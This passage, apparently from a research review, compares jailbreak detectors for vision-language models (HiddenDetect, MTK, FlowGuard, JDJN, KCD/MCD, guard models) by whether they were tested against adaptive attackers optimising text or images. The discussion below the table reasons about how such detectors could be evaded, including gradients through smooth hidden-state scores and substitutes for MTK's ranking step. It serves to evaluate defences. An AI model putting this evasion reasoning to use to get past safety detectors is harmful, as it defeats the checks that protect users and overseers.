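| Study and detector | Protected model | What attackers optimised against the detector | Attackers' knowledge of the detector | Joint success reported? | Guard model tested equally? |
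|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues: HiddenDetect, SaP, HSF, GradSafe | Llama 2, Vicuna | Text | Full | As a product of two rates | No |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues: MTK | Llama 2, Vicuna | Text | Full, but attacked through substitutes | As a product of two rates | No |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues: MTK, HiddenDetect, JailDAM and four others | LLaVA-1.6, Qwen-VL | Nothing; fixed image attacks | None | No | No |
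| Yeon and colleagues: FlowGuard | VLMs | Text, images and both | Full, with a stand-in for the final step | Only in the test that optimised text and image towards the same compliant opening (11.2%) | No |
| Gan and colleagues: JDJN | VLMs | Images | Designed to evade it | None found; 90% detected | None found |
| Hua and colleagues: KCD, MCD | LLaVA-1.6, Qwen2.5-VL | Nothing in the main experiments | None | No | No |
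| Azov and colleagues: SALLIE | Phi-3.5, Gemma-3 | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Zhang, Mistry and colleagues: CLIP classifier | Four Qwen3-VL models, Kimi-VL | Images, word vectors and both | Unclear | Yes, for the whole system | No |
| Chi and colleagues: Llama Guard 3 Vision | None | Images or text | Full | No | The guard was the target |

No study in the table optimised images against HiddenDetect. Attackers have been shown to evade it only with text, and the evidence that it works on images is limited to attacks that were not designed to evade it. JDJN is the only hidden-state detector in the table that was tested on images designed to evade it. Its 90% detection rate is encouraging, but does not measure how often the remaining 10% drew harmful answers.

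MTK has withstood adaptive attacks through text, but its tests on images used only fixed sets. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' overview lists MTK and JailGuard as the only detectors that both handle images and withstand adaptive attacks, but MTK's rating is based on text attacks. An attacker who adjusted pixels would no longer have to choose words, but would still need a substitute for MTK's ranking step. Optimised images should weaken MTK considerably if it was protected by the difficulty of choosing words, but may change little if it held up because attackers' substitutes for the ranking step were poor. The text results don't show which explanation is right.

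Hua and colleagues' experiments on KCD and MCD included some images optimised to jailbreak a VLM. They acknowledge that attackers could study their method and adapt to it, but their main experiments do not include such an attacker. Both detectors compare hidden states with stored examples through a smooth score, so an attacker with full access should have a usable gradient to follow, unlike one facing MTK. It is unknown whether following that gradient would preserve the harmful answer.

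The guard column contains no equal test, as none of the studies in the table reports an attack in which one image had to jailbreak the VLM, evade a hidden-state detector and mislead a separate guard. In the closest comparison, Hua and colleagues ran HiddenDetect and LLaVaGuard, a guard model for images, on fixed attacks. HiddenDetect had the higher overall AUROC (0.805 against 0.755), but LLaVaGuard did much better on FigStep (0.836 against 0.577). Chi and colleagues attacked a guard through images without requiring those images to jailbreak a VLM, and Yeon and colleagues' adaptive attackers targeted only FlowGuard.
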